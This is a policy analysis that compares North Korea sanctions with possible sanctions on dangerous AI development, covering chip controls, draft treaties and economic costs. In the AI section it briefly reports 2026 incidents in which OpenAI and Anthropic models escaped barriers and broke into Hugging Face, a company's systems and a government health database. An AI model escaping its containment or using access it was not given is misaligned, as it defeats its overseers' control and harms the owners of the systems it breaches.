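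The arsenal is still growing. *North Korea's Expanding Production of Uranium and Conventional Missiles* (Van Diepen, 2026) describes an expansion of enrichment, and *What Kim Jong Un's latest nuclear tour signals about his stance* (Panda, 2026) calls Kim's November 2026 inspection of warheads his most significant since 2023. North Korea mines its own uranium, so the trade bans could slow enrichment only by keeping out foreign parts and materials or by reducing the money available. They may have done so, but nobody knows how large the arsenal would be without them. Other nuclear states are also expanding or improving their arsenals, and SIPRI's *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026) reports that all nine continued to modernise their weapons in 2025.

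### Stolen cryptocurrency

The export bans cost North Korea roughly $2.7 billion a year, based on its 2015 exports. It has since found two large sources of income that the bans do not cover, in addition to the smuggling and overseas labour they were supposed to stop.

North Korean hackers have stolen about $12.8 billion in cryptocurrency in 100 thefts since 2017, according to *North Korea Has Stolen USD 12.8 Billion in Crypto* by TRM Labs, a company that traces digital payments. They took $7.4 billion of it in 2026. The thefts from 2017 to 2025 therefore total $5.4 billion, an average of $600 million a year, which would have replaced less than a quarter of the lost exports. This comparison understates what the thefts were worth to the government, because exports such as coal and clothing cost money to produce.

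Most of the 2026 total comes from the evening of 29 October, when hackers emptied accounts belonging to Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange. Estimates of the loss range from $6.3 billion to $6.4 billion. Chainalysis' *The $6.4 Billion Binance Exploit* (2026) attributes the theft to a North Korean group known as TraderTraitor, based on how the money moved in the first hours. The FBI reached the same conclusion two days after the theft. It had already blamed the group for stealing $1.5 billion from another exchange, Bybit, in 2025, according to ABC News' *FBI blames North Korea for stolen billions from Binance in biggest hack* (2026).

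North Korea can spend much less than it stole. Part of the haul was in stablecoins, digital tokens tied to the dollar, whose issuers can freeze them. Chainalysis found that the thieves exchanged $325 million in stablecoins for $285 million in ether, a currency that no company controls, losing 12 per cent in about 20 minutes. The freezes started less than an hour after the theft began. TRM Labs reports that companies and a blockchain's security council froze nearly $2.7 billion, and that the hackers still held $2.4 billion in assets that no issuer can freeze. That leaves about $1.3 billion, which they had presumably passed on or lost in conversion.

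They must still turn the coins into money or goods without anyone blocking the payments, which could take months. But $2.4 billion is almost as much as the export bans cost North Korea in a year.

Trade sanctions are badly suited to stopping theft, because there is no willing buyer whom a government could forbid to trade. Wertz notes that the UN resolutions do not directly mention cryptocurrency. A state can apply the general ban on financing the weapons programmes to stolen coins, but the quick action in October came from private companies that could freeze their own tokens. Radcliffe reports in *FBI Says North Korea Behind $6 Billion Binance Crypto Theft* that American agencies regard the thefts as a major source of money for the weapons programmes.

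### Shells and soldiers for Russia

North Korea has probably earned even more from Russia's war in Ukraine. Bloomberg estimated that it took in about $22 billion in foreign income between 2022 and 2025, nearly all of it from arms sales and military help to Russia, according to UZA's *Sanksiyaga qaramay, Shimoliy Koreya Rossiyaga harbiy yordamdan taxminan 22 milliard dollar daromad* (2026). That would be an average of $5.5 billion a year, about twice what the export bans cost it.

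The $22 billion figure may be a ceiling, since Економічна правда's *Небачені раніше суми* reports the same estimate as "up to" that amount. El Imparcial's *Rusia pagó hasta 14 mil 400 millones de dólares* (2026) gives another estimate of at most $14.4 billion for Russia's payments for weapons and soldiers, and equates that sum to over half of North Korea's economy.

Little of this income came from soldiers. UZA cites research that Russia paid about $2,000 each for 16,000 to 22,000 troops, plus compensation for those killed. Even if the $2,000 was a monthly rate, the pay would come to only about $400 million to $500 million a year. Most of the income must have come from ammunition. Ukrainian intelligence believes that by the end of 2025 North Korea was supplying up to half of the shells Russia needed in its two most common calibres.

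The total therefore depends mainly on the price of a shell, which neither government has published. The MSMT reported that North Korea shipped as many as nine million artillery rounds and rockets to Russia in 2024. Nine million would have brought in $4.5 billion at an assumed $500 each, or $9 billion at $1,000. Russia may also have paid partly in oil, food, air defences or technical help, which are hard to value in dollars. If North Korea had received $5.5 billion a year in cash, its economy might have grown faster than the 3 to 4 per cent that the Bank of Korea estimates, unless the government saved much of the money or spent it on weapons.

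The Council had banned North Korean arms exports long before it banned coal exports, and Russia had voted for the arms ban. Sanctions that cut off revenue depend on other states refusing to buy. Russia, a permanent member of the Council, bought the arms anyway because it needed them more than it wanted the sanctions to work.

### The veto that ended the Panel of Experts

By early 2024 the Panel of Experts was investigating those arms shipments. The Council had renewed the Panel's mandate every year since 2009, and on 28 March 2024 thirteen members voted to renew it again. China abstained and Russia vetoed the renewal. South Korea's ambassador compared the veto to destroying a security camera to avoid being caught. Russia's ambassador said the Panel had lost its objectivity and served Western interests. Russia had wanted the Council to put an expiry date on the sanctions themselves and to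 review them every year, which the United States and its allies would not accept.

Russia could end the Panel's investigations with a single veto because the Panel's mandate expired every spring unless the Council renewed it. The sanctions stay in force until the Council votes to lift them, so Russia could not end them alone.

Eleven countries founded the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team (MSMT) in October 2024 to take over the monitoring: Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. It published its first report in May 2025, according to *다국적 제재 모니터링팀(MSMT), 출범 7개월 만에 첫 대북 보고서 발표* (유, 2025).

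The MSMT is in one respect freer than the Panel was, because Russia cannot veto it or hold up its reports. In 2018, Russian pressure led to changes in a Panel report. But the Panel included Chinese and Russian experts, which made its findings harder to dismiss, and it reported to a Council committee that could act on them. The MSMT can only urge governments to investigate. It also concedes that it cannot independently verify everything in the media reports it cites, though it expresses high confidence in its conclusions.

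The sanctions remain binding on all UN members, and parts of the UN system for administering them still work. The 1718 Committee amended an entry on its blacklist on 13 November 2026, according to a UN notice reproduced in Mr. Sanctions' *Security Council 1718 Sanctions Committee Updates One Entry on Its Sanctions List* (2026). Some states also still enforce the bans. Cambodia has seized three ships for carrying North Korean cargo, according to an American government memorandum reported in Jooheon Kim's *Cambodia seized three ships for carrying North Korean cargo, US says* (2026). The memorandum attributes the seizures to American efforts to strengthen Cambodian enforcement, but a similar approach is unlikely to work on Russia or China.

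### Could stricter enforcement have worked?

Defenders of the sanctions argue that the measures never had a proper trial. Sung-Yoon Lee, in the collection by Keough and colleagues, wrote in 2018 that the sanctions had become meaningful only in 2016 and needed more time, and that South Korea had too often relaxed the pressure in the hope of reconciliation. Rüdiger Frank, who takes the opposite view in the same collection, cites a study which found that sanctions work best when governments impose them quickly and decisively. The Council took eleven years to build up its sanctions, which gave North Korea time to adapt.

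There is extensive evidence of weak enforcement, from smuggled coal and oil to workers on student visas. Robert Huish found one area, shipping, where stricter rules seemed to work. He argued that the 2017 sanctions had pushed shipowners and insurers to drop customers who might be trading with North Korea. The later growth in smuggling suggests that this success depended on continued policing.

The argument that sanctions could never have worked starts from the purpose of the weapons. Joong-ho Kim argued that if the government considers its weapons essential to its survival, any sanctions will have a limited effect. He observed that tests had grown larger as sanctions became harsher, and that isolation helped the leadership control who received scarce goods. South Korea's closure of the Kaesong complex in 2016 cost North Korea about $100 million a year, but North Korea carried out its fifth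 nuclear test seven months later. Frank thinks it does not matter whether the sanctions failed because they were a bad tool or because states applied them badly, since North Korea got the bomb either way.

That distinction matters to anyone deciding whether to tighten or abandon sanctions. Some of Frank's evidence also dates from too early to settle the question. He relied partly on state budget revenue up to 2017 and on full shops and busy roads during a visit in May 2018, before the bans had had their full effect.

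North Korea's own border closure during the pandemic provides a better test, because it hurt trade more than the sanctions had. The government kept the border shut and went on launching missiles. A government that will impose such losses on its own people to keep out a virus would probably bear similar losses to keep its nuclear weapons. The comparison is imperfect, because Kim could reopen the border whenever he chose but could not lift the sanctions. Even so, closing the remaining loopholes seems very unlikely to have led him to disarm.

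Justin Hastings, also writing in the collection, warned that strict enforcement could backfire. With fewer legal ways to earn money, North Korea would rely more on selling weapons, and its people would depend more on the state. North Korea's arms sales to Russia fit the first part of his prediction, although Russia's need for shells would probably have led to them anyway.

The sanctions did achieve something, because they led North Korea to offer at the Hanoi summit to close Yongbyon. The offer fell far short of disarmament, and North Korea might not have kept its word. Still, the sanctions seem to have been strong enough to secure a limit on the production of nuclear material, while the United States was trying to get North Korea to give up its whole arsenal.

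Such a limit would now be harder to obtain because Kim has more warheads, other sources of income and a friendly permanent member on the Council. Panda thinks the warhead inspection of November 2026 may have signalled the kind of arms control talks Kim would accept. A month earlier, eleven countries and the European Union had called for continued enforcement of the sanctions. North Korea's foreign ministry replied that pressure would not affect the country's position as a nuclear weapons state, according to The Korea Times' *N. Korea slams multination statement backing anti-Pyongyang sanctions as 'strategic failure'* (2026).

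## Would sanctions on a dangerous AI programme widen in the same way?

Sanctions on a dangerous AI programme would probably widen, but mostly along the supply chain for computing power. Training a leading AI model takes thousands of specialised chips that only a few companies can make, so governments would have little reason to ban the target's seafood or textiles. They would have more reason to restrict servers, rented computing and electrical equipment, which hospitals and banks also need. The Security Council might never adopt such measures, because the two leading AI powers could each veto them.

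### What the Security Council has done about AI

The Council held its first meeting on AI in July 2023, under a British presidency, according to Reuters' *UN Security Council meets for first time on AI risks* (2023). It has debated AI several times since but has imposed no measures. In a joint statement in December 2025, four members (Slovenia, France, Denmark and Greece) recalled the Council's responsibility for peace but took no position on how to govern AI. The Stimson Center, a Washington research institute, reads the careful wording as a sign that UN members disagree about whether the Council should have any role.

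In July 2026, OpenAI models got round the barriers meant to keep them off the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Anthropic models also entered a company's systems without permission. France's foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, says in *Les Nations unies face aux puissances de l'intelligence artificielle* (2026) that France called a Security Council meeting on 23 September because of these incidents. *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026), from the Center on International Cooperation, describes it as the Council's first meeting on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI.

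The invited speakers asked for much milder measures than sanctions. According to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026), the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic wanted common testing standards and a system for reporting incidents. Anthropic's Dario Amodei also proposed narrow agreements, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. The AI scientist Yoshua Bengio called for licensing the most advanced AI, according to Stanciuc's *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk* (2026). In November the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, asked the Council for common baselines and independent oversight, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026).

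Before imposing sanctions, the Council would have to determine that there is a threat to the peace under Article 39 of the UN Charter. The Center on International Cooperation's *The United Nations Security Council in the Age of AI Conflict* calls the implications of AI for such a determination "underdeveloped". It argues that the Council was built to deal with identifiable actors, whereas an AI-enabled attack can be hard to attribute.

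France suggested one legal route in September, when it argued that AI gives more people the expertise to carry out cyber, biological and chemical attacks, which would bring AI within the Security Council's remit. Resolution 1540 of 2004 is a useful precedent, because in it the Council treated the spread of biological and chemical weapons as a threat to peace and ordered every state to keep them from terrorists. Article 39 of the UN Charter doesn't define a threat to peace, so the Council could apply the article to AI whenever enough members wanted to.

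### Sanctions in the draft treaties

The most detailed proposal comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a group that believes AI far smarter than humans could cause human extinction. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) set out a full draft of an agreement led by the United States and China. It would ban any training run that uses more than 10<sup>24</sup> operations, or basic arithmetic steps. It would also ban clusters of more than 16 H100 chips, or their equivalent, outside monitored buildings. The H100 is a data-centre chip made by the American company Nvidia.

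A member that suspected another of cheating would complain to it directly. The accused state would have 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself. If an Executive Council, at first just the United States and China, then found a violation, it could demand more monitoring, require the state to give up hardware, or call for sanctions.

For the gravest cases, the draft allows "Protective Actions", which range from cyber sabotage to military strikes on data centres. States should normally try other means first, and the draft lists trade restrictions or economic sanctions, asset restrictions, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council. A related draft treaty on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* has the same list.

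Neither list specifies which trade to restrict or how much. The drafts put much tighter limits on force than on sanctions. A state that takes a Protective Action must name the AI assets it is targeting, publish the conditions for stopping, stop once they are met, and minimise harm to civilians where practical. These rules don't apply to the sanctions that come before force, so a coalition could ban half a country's trade without explaining what would end the ban. The UN sanctions on North Korea have the same gap.

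Scher and colleagues cite North Korea as an example of a state that left a treaty, accepted the sanctions and kept building weapons. To make leaving harder, they propose that a withdrawing state give 12 months' notice and remove or disable its chip clusters. It would still face Protective Actions if it resumed dangerous work.

Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, expects less from penalties. He notes that violations might lead to sanctions or a referral to the Security Council, but assumes that material penalties would do little to constrain the great powers. Their main reason to comply would be to protect their reputations. The strength of that motive depends on whether they would still gain much from trade with other countries once they had advanced AI, which Finke considers uncertain.

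### How American chip controls widened

The closest real case is the American effort to keep advanced AI chips from China. It began with named companies, including the telecoms firm Huawei, which the United States put on a trade blacklist in 2019. In October 2022 the US Commerce Department began requiring a licence to send advanced chips to any buyer in China, and it also restricted the equipment for making them.

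Nvidia responded by designing slightly weaker chips for the Chinese market, and a year later the department changed the limits to cover those too. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes the controls as expanding since 2022, though "in fits and starts". In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a licensing system for chip sales worldwide that also covered some model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Companies and allies protested, and in May the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule.

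Chinese companies could still rent time in other countries on chips they weren't allowed to buy, as TechSpot explains in *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware abroad*. On 19 November 2026 the Commerce Department closed most of that gap. Sellers now need a licence if they know the chips will go to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that provides significant computing power to companies based in China or other countries under an American arms embargo. They also need one for sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, unless the buyer is a qualifying American-owned company. In the same rule the department formally repealed most of the AI Diffusion Rule, including its control on model weights.

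The controls have therefore spread from named firms to a whole country, and then to companies that rent out computing power and other countries that might help it. The Security Council similarly closed one exemption after another for North Korean coal. But in four years the US restrictions have stayed within computing. The United States has not cited the AI threat to ban Chinese clothing or fish, whereas the Council did ban North Korean exports of textiles and seafood.

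Chips may be only part of the reason for this restraint. A general trade ban would also hurt the United States badly because China's economy is so large, and a smaller target might therefore face broader measures. The American controls also show that widening can be reversed when the companies and allies harmed by it object strongly enough.

### What would count as a test?

The Security Council knew when each North Korean nuclear test took place and who was responsible, because seismometers around the world recorded the tests and North Korea announced them. A banned AI training run would be harder to detect, because it would happen inside a building and its operators would have good reason to keep it secret.

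AI incidents like those of 2026 could prompt the Council to act, as nuclear tests did with North Korea. The break-in at Hugging Face ended on 13 July and the Council met 72 days later, so a visible accident was enough to get AI onto its agenda. On the day of the meeting, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had accessed a government database of health statistics. Such incidents could happen much more often than nuclear tests, which would give the Council more occasions to act.

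Accidents are worse evidence, though. OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed their own, and Barrot doubted that governments had heard about all of them. A secret programme would disclose nothing. An accident also doesn't prove that a government intended harm or broke a particular limit.

Other possible triggers have different weaknesses. Satellite images can show a large data centre under construction, but not whether it will train a banned model or run a bank's website. The release of a powerful model is hard to miss, but by then the training is over and others may already have copied it. A whistleblower could reveal a training run while it was still under way, which is why Scher and colleagues want to offer informants asylum, but the Council would then have to decide whether to believe one person.

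### Exemptions for civilian computing

Any ban on AI chips would probably exempt some civilian users, such as hospitals that use them to read scans and universities that use them to model the climate. The same chips can train a dangerous model at night, so an exemption for hospitals could allow what the ban was meant to stop, as the livelihood exemption for coal did.

Inspectors would have one advantage over the customs officers who dealt with coal, because with access to a data centre they could check what its chips were doing. Scher and colleagues point out that training a model with 2025 methods needs much faster connections between chips than running a finished one. A hospital whose chips were linked by slow cables could therefore use an existing model but would struggle to train a new one. Scher and colleagues' draft lets countries keep their chips as long as inspectors can monitor them.

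This could keep sanctions narrow in a country that admits inspectors. A government hiding a banned programme probably wouldn't admit them, and the Council would then have to choose between trusting that government and cutting off the hospitals too.

Rented computing is harder to deal with. Scher and colleagues describe a company in one country that hires someone in a second country to operate chips in a third. If that company trained a banned model, sanctions on its home country alone would leave the chips running. The November 2026 rule addresses this by regulating data centres worldwide, but it exempts small amounts of computing. A data centre can provide up to 12 million units of "total processing performance", an American measure of chip power, without a licence. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the exemption covers roughly 760 of them.

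That is enough for a training run that the MIRI draft would ban. At half its top speed, an H100 performs about 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second, so 760 of them would reach the draft's limit in about 15 days:

10<sup>24</sup> ÷ (760 × 10<sup>15</sup>) ≈ 1.3 million seconds ≈ 15 days

A cluster of 16, the largest the draft would leave unmonitored, would take about two years. The American threshold makes sense for its purpose, which is to stop much larger runs. But a government that wanted to enforce the MIRI limit would have to regulate many more customers, including far smaller ones.

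Progress in software would push the limits down further. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls to a third each year. At that rate, it would fall by a factor of about seven over 660 days, the time in which the Council passed its five sectoral resolutions on North Korea. A limit of 16 chips would have to drop to two to give the same protection. Eventually ordinary home computers would be powerful enough to matter. The North Korean sanctions faced no such pressure, because the amount of coal needed to pay for a missile didn't shrink every year. To prevent this progress, the MIRI draft also bans research into more efficient training, but that research may be even harder to police than chips.

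### Money matters less than chips

The argument for banning North Korea's coal exports could also be made for AI, since money from any export can buy chips. But it is much weaker for AI, because a small banned programme costs so little.

Scher and colleagues put the price of 16 H100s at about $500,000 in 2025. At that price, the 760 chips in the example above would cost about $24 million, before networking and a building. North Korea's recorded exports in 2018, with all the trade bans in force, were ten times that. Even under sanctions that heavy, it could have afforded the chips if anyone had been willing to sell them, so revenue denial would be close to useless against a programme of this size.

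Cutting off funds makes more sense against a company at the frontier, which depends on investors and paying customers to fund data centres that cost billions. Freezing its assets and banning foreigners from buying its AI services would hurt it directly, without restricting the rest of its country's trade. A rich government could still use taxes to replace the company's lost income, which might tempt the Council to target the government's revenue too.

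Input denial looks more promising because so few companies can make advanced chips. Nvidia designs most of them, the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures them, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the finest circuits. A handful of governments could stop new supplies, whereas cutting off coal or oil requires cooperation from the many countries that trade them. Those governments could also keep the ban narrow, because a country can live without new AI chips more easily than without fuel.

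A chip ban doesn't remove chips the target already has. If those were enough for the programme, the Council would have to restrict other inputs, such as electricity, cooling equipment and spare parts. A data centre often draws its power from the same grid as nearby homes, so a ban on transformers or generator fuel would hurt civilians, much as the machinery ban did in North Korea. Concentrated supply therefore favours narrow sanctions only if governments impose them before the target has stocked up.

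### Whose consent would be needed?

The United States, as the main supplier of AI chips, is in a position comparable to China's as North Korea's main customer. American export rules cover many chips made abroad with American technology, and the US government can apply them without a Security Council vote.

China's consent would still matter, because Chinese companies make AI chips too. Their chips are weaker than Nvidia's, but a buyer who couldn't get Nvidia's could use more of them. If only the United States and its allies imposed a ban, China would gain a customer and a reason to keep it supplied. If China joined the ban, almost nobody else could supply the chips. Scher and colleagues therefore build their draft around a coalition of the United States and China, which they expect nearly all other states to join.

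Their plan works best against a third country. If the United States or China were the target, the coalition would lose one of its two leaders, and the other could hardly stop its rival by refusing to sell it chips. Finke's emphasis on reputation applies mainly to this case.

### Can sanctions keep up?

The Council took 660 days to go from its first sectoral resolution on North Korea to its last. Finke reports that the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months, and that the fastest plan for a one-gigawatt centre would take 12 months. A builder who kept to that 12-month plan could spend almost ten months of the 660 days training models in the finished centre.

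This comparison slightly understates what sanctions could do. The Council can act within days when its members agree, and a construction site gives months of warning before any training begins. A state that can't buy chips or transformers openly would also build more slowly than the companies behind Finke's figures. If the Council banned chip sales when the foundations were laid, the state could finish the hall and have no chips to put in it.

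| Step | Time |
| --- | --- |
| Explanation due from an accused state under the MIRI draft | 5 days |
| Council's fastest sectoral resolution on North Korea | 8 days after the test |
| A run of 10<sup>24</sup> operations on 760 H100s | About 15 days |
| Council's slowest sectoral resolution on North Korea | 82 days after the test |
| Fastest frontier data centre so far | About 4 months |
| Fastest planned gigawatt data centre | 12 months |
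| From the first sectoral resolution to the fifth | 660 days |

Gradual widening makes sense only if there is time for another round. North Korea tested weapons for years, so the Security Council could use each new resolution to try to slow the next stage. An AI developer with enough chips might finish a banned model before the first vote, and sanctions could not take away its knowledge of how to build another.

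Under the MIRI draft, a coalition might skip wider sanctions and go straight to an attack. The draft normally requires states to try sanctions before they sabotage or bomb a data centre, but not in "emergencies and time-sensitive situations". A small banned run can take two weeks, so almost any government could describe it as time-sensitive.

### A hypothetical: three rounds against a mid-sized state

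In this invented case, Country X has not accepted an international limit of 10<sup>24</sup> operations on AI training runs. A company there uses its 5,000 H100s to start a run of 10<sup>25</sup> operations, ten times the limit, which takes 23 days. A whistleblower reveals the run on the first day. The Security Council then acts at the pace it kept with North Korea in 2016 and 2017, passing its first resolution after 56 days and another every 165 days, the average gap between the five sectoral resolutions.

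| Round | Day | New measures | What still gets through |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 56 | Asset freeze on the company, travel bans on its managers, ban on AI chip sales except to hospitals, banks and universities | The company borrows a university's new chips and rents more abroad |
| 2 | 221 | Ban on all AI chips and servers, ban on renting computing power to anyone in Country X | The company keeps its 5,000 chips and pays its bills by selling AI services |
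| 3 | 386 | Ban on generators, transformers and cooling equipment, ban on buying software and data services from Country X | Smugglers bring in spare parts |

The run ends 33 days before the first vote. The Council goes further in the second round because the company has released its new model and someone has traced the university's chips. By the third round, one of the company's models has broken into a foreign hospital, and members feel they must respond. They have already banned chips, so they target electricity and income.

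The measures in the first round are mostly targeted. In the third round, the Council restricts equipment that every factory and power station in Country X needs, and the jobs of programmers who have never trained a model. By day 386, the company's original chips could have completed 16 runs of the same size.

If the company doesn't yet own the chips, however, the ban in the first round might be enough, provided that inspectors checked the exempt universities and foreign data centres refused to rent to the company. The Council would then have no obvious reason for a second round. Country X could also end the dispute by letting inspectors in, if the Council had promised to lift the sanctions in return.

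### Why a permanent member could veto the first round

Sanctions would start with the Security Council finding a threat to peace, which would be awkward for the United States and China. Scher and colleagues estimate that training two models from 2025, China's DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, took four to five times the number of operations their draft allows for each. If the Council declared a training run of that size in Country X a threat to peace, other states would ask why a similar run in California or Hangzhou was not.

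All five permanent members of the Security Council had nuclear weapons when they sanctioned North Korea for building them. They had a legal basis for this distinction because the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognised those five as nuclear-weapon states and forbade its other members to acquire such weapons. No treaty specifies which countries may train advanced AI.

Current politics make a veto even more likely. In September 2025 the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, rejected "centralized control and global governance of AI" before the Council, according to the Arms Control Association's *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI*. A year later President Trump called international oversight of AI a "globalist scheme" (Roytburg, 2026, *Trump calls AI oversight a 'globalist scheme'*). That month, the United States and China both stayed out of a call by more than 20 countries for binding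 safety measures. China is more open to the UN. The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026) describes it as not opposed to international oversight there, though voting for sanctions would go much further than supporting oversight.

Russia told the Council in September that states should decide on controls over AI at the national level, according to Xinhua's Chinese-language report. Finke's scenario, in which the NATO countries and China sign an agreement, would include four of the five permanent members but not Russia. If Country X sold Russia weapons or computing power, Russia could protect it with a veto, as it protected North Korea from the Panel of Experts.

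A serious enough accident could change these positions, as North Korea's tests changed China's. If it didn't, the governments that control the chip supply could still impose most of the first round themselves. The third round would be much harder to impose without the Council, because dozens of countries make generators and transformers, and many would keep selling them.

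## What pressure on a whole economy over AI would cost

Broad sanctions over AI would reduce the incomes of people in the target country. The states imposing the sanctions would lose trade and might face retaliation, and other countries would lose or profit as trade moved elsewhere. The sanctions would also cause the loss of civilian uses of AI, which no earlier sanctions have done.

The North Korean case is informative mainly about the first of these. Giving up trade with North Korea cost other countries too little to be a good guide to what they would pay in a larger case. For civilian AI, the closest precedent is the machinery ban, which blocked water pumps along with machine tools.

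### What sanctions do to growth

UN sanctions reduce a country's annual growth in GDP per head by an average of 2.3 to 3.5 percentage points, according to *The Impact of UN and US Economic Sanctions on GDP Growth* (Neuenkirch and Neumeier, 2014). The paper uses data from 1976 to 2012 on 68 countries that had been under UN or US sanctions, and controls for war, repression and the level of democracy. The effect faded over ten years. Near-total embargoes cut growth by more than 5 points, while US sanctions cut it by 0.5 to 0.9 points. The journal version, which has the same title (Neuenkirch and Neumeier, 2015), covers 160 countries and puts the UN effect at more than 2 points.

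North Korea's record roughly fits these figures. The Bank of Korea estimates that the North's economy shrank by an average of 2.4 per cent a year from 2017 to 2019. If it would otherwise have grown by 1 per cent a year, the shortfall was 3.4 percentage points a year.

The estimate for embargoes is the most relevant to pressure on a whole economy, but it has the weakest evidence behind it. The data contain 200 country-years of UN sanctions, of which 12 per cent were near-total embargoes, so the figure of 5 points is based on about 24 country-years.

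As in the research on mortality, some of the damage attributed to sanctions may come from the crisis that led to them. Libya's GDP fell by more than half in 2011, when it had a civil war and came under new international sanctions. Estimates can also understate the damage from sanctions if a country is growing quickly for other reasons, as Singapore did after independence while under Indonesian sanctions. *Do Sanctions Affect Growth?* (Kwon, Syropoulos and Yotov, 2022) uses both examples to argue that earlier estimates are unreliable.

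Neuenkirch and Neumeier tested for this by looking at countries that a veto had spared from UN sanctions, and found no loss of growth in them. But Rodríguez (2023), in *Estimating causal effects of sanctions impacts*, points out that a country with an ally willing to veto sanctions may also have an ally willing to keep trading with it.

*The Economic Effects of International Sanctions* (Gutmann, Neuenkirch and Neumeier 2021), a later study by the same two economists and a co-author, compares sanctioned countries with countries that were only threatened with sanctions. It finds that GDP per head falls by 2.8 per cent over the first two years and does not recover within three years after the sanctions end. The sanctioned economies had not been declining beforehand, which strengthens the case that sanctions caused the fall. But some threatened countries may have avoided sanctions by changing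 their policies, and those changes could have helped their economies. The study also attributes most of the damage to American and financial sanctions, which is hard to reconcile with the earlier finding that UN sanctions do several times more harm.

Kwon and colleagues instead predicted sanctions from how many the sanctioning government imposed around the world that year, reasoning that a government's general readiness to impose sanctions does not depend on one target's economy. They estimated that each additional sanction lowers GDP per head by 0.39 per cent, compared with 0.14 per cent in a simple regression. They found no significant effect over eight years or longer. The estimate would still be biased if a regional crisis damaged several economies and led to sanctions on all of them.

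*On the Effects of Sanctions on Trade and Welfare* (Felbermayr, Syropoulos and colleagues, 2019) used a model of world trade to estimate that lifting the sanctions on Iran, a large target, would raise the country's real income per head by about 4.2 per cent.

| Study | Sanctions | Estimated effect on the target |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Neuenkirch and Neumeier (2014) | UN, average | Growth 2.3–3.5 points lower a year, fading over ten years |
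| Neuenkirch and Neumeier (2014) | UN, near-total embargo | Growth more than 5 points lower a year |
| Neuenkirch and Neumeier (2014) | United States | Growth 0.5–0.9 points lower a year, for seven years |
| Gutmann and colleagues | UN, EU and United States | GDP per head 2.8% lower after two years |
| Kwon and colleagues | Each additional sanction | GDP per head 0.39% lower |
| Felbermayr and colleagues (2019) | Iran | Income per head would rise 4.2% without them |

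Most studies find that sanctions do harm, but they disagree on how much. *Sanctions and Imports of Essential Goods* (Rodríguez 2022) lists 32 studies of living conditions under sanctions, 30 of which found negative effects. That count is weaker evidence than it appears, because many of the studies use overlapping data and journals are more likely to publish studies that find an effect.

### Why North Korean percentages do not carry over

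Kim and colleagues estimate a loss to North Korean manufacturing of 12.9 per cent under the sanctions and 43.7 per cent under a full embargo. These estimates would not apply to an economy like China's, because their model treats North Korea as too small to affect world prices. When it stops selling textiles, foreign buyers pay the same as before. If a large exporter stopped selling, world prices would rise and its customers would bear part of the loss.

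North Korea also finds foreign goods unusually hard to replace. A large industrial economy makes more of what it needs and can switch suppliers more easily.

Openness, by contrast, raises the cost of a ban. In the earlier example with an elasticity of 5, a total import ban raised costs by 6 per cent for a country that bought a fifth of its goods abroad. If it bought two fifths abroad, costs would rise by 14 per cent. A rich trading country with few industries of its own could therefore lose more than a large country that makes most things at home.

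A large economy can also find other customers, as China did in 2025 when the United States raised tariffs. China's exports to the United States fell by 20 per cent, but its total exports rose by 5.5 per cent, according to *China posts strong growth in goods exports and flat import performance* (2026) from BOFIT, the Bank of Finland's research institute. Exports rose by 26 per cent to Africa and by 13 per cent to South-East Asia, though many of the goods sent to South-East Asia end up in the United States or Europe. North Korea has no such choice, because China accounted for 98.2 per cent of its trade in 2025, according to The Korea Times (2026).

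UN sanctions would forbid these detours, but somebody would have to enforce the ban. There is little experience with trade bans this broad. Countries under American, European or UN sanctions produce 29 per cent of world GDP, according to CEPR's *The human consequences of economic sanctions*, but most of those sanctions don't restrict ordinary trade. Since 2003, fewer than one in a thousand pairs of countries have had a complete trade ban between them, according to *Economic Sanctions*, a research review by Felbermayr, Morgan and colleagues (2024).

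A smaller percentage fall in income could still cause more suffering if the country is larger. A 1 per cent fall in a country of a billion people affects forty times as many people as live in North Korea.

### The cost of enforcement

The review by Felbermayr and colleagues finds that sanctions usually bring only small, short-lived costs for the states that impose them. Those states tend to be much larger than their targets, and they choose which trade to give up. China's trade with North Korea, an extreme example, came to $2.73 billion in 2025, according to The Standard's *China North Korea trade recovers to near pre pandemic levels*. South Korean figures imply about $3.1 billion, probably because they add an estimate for crude oil, which China leaves out.

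China's trade in goods with the world was $6.35 trillion that year. At that rate, China trades as much in under four hours as it does with North Korea in a year. *North Korea’s trade with China slumps despite new bridge opening* (Sokolin, 2026) puts trade between the two countries at $254 million for October 2026, which equals about 21 minutes of China's trade with the world.

Trade between the major AI powers is far larger than North Korea's was. The table uses American figures from the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *U.S. International Trade in Goods and Services, December and Annual 2025* (2026). The shares are approximate because Chinese and American statistics differ.

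| Goods trade in 2025 | Value | Share of the first country's goods trade |
| --- | --- | --- |
| China with North Korea | $2.7 billion | 0.04% |
| China with the United States | $415 billion | 6.5% |
| United States with China | $415 billion | 7.4% |
| United States with Taiwan | $256 billion | 4.5% |

If a country loses 10 cents for every dollar of trade it gives up, ending all trade with North Korea would cost China $273 million a year, or about 20 cents per person. At the same rate, ending all trade with the United States would cost China $41 billion a year, or about $30 per person. The real difference is probably greater, because a country can replace a few imports cheaply but would have to pay proportionally more to replace hundreds of billions of dollars' worth at once.

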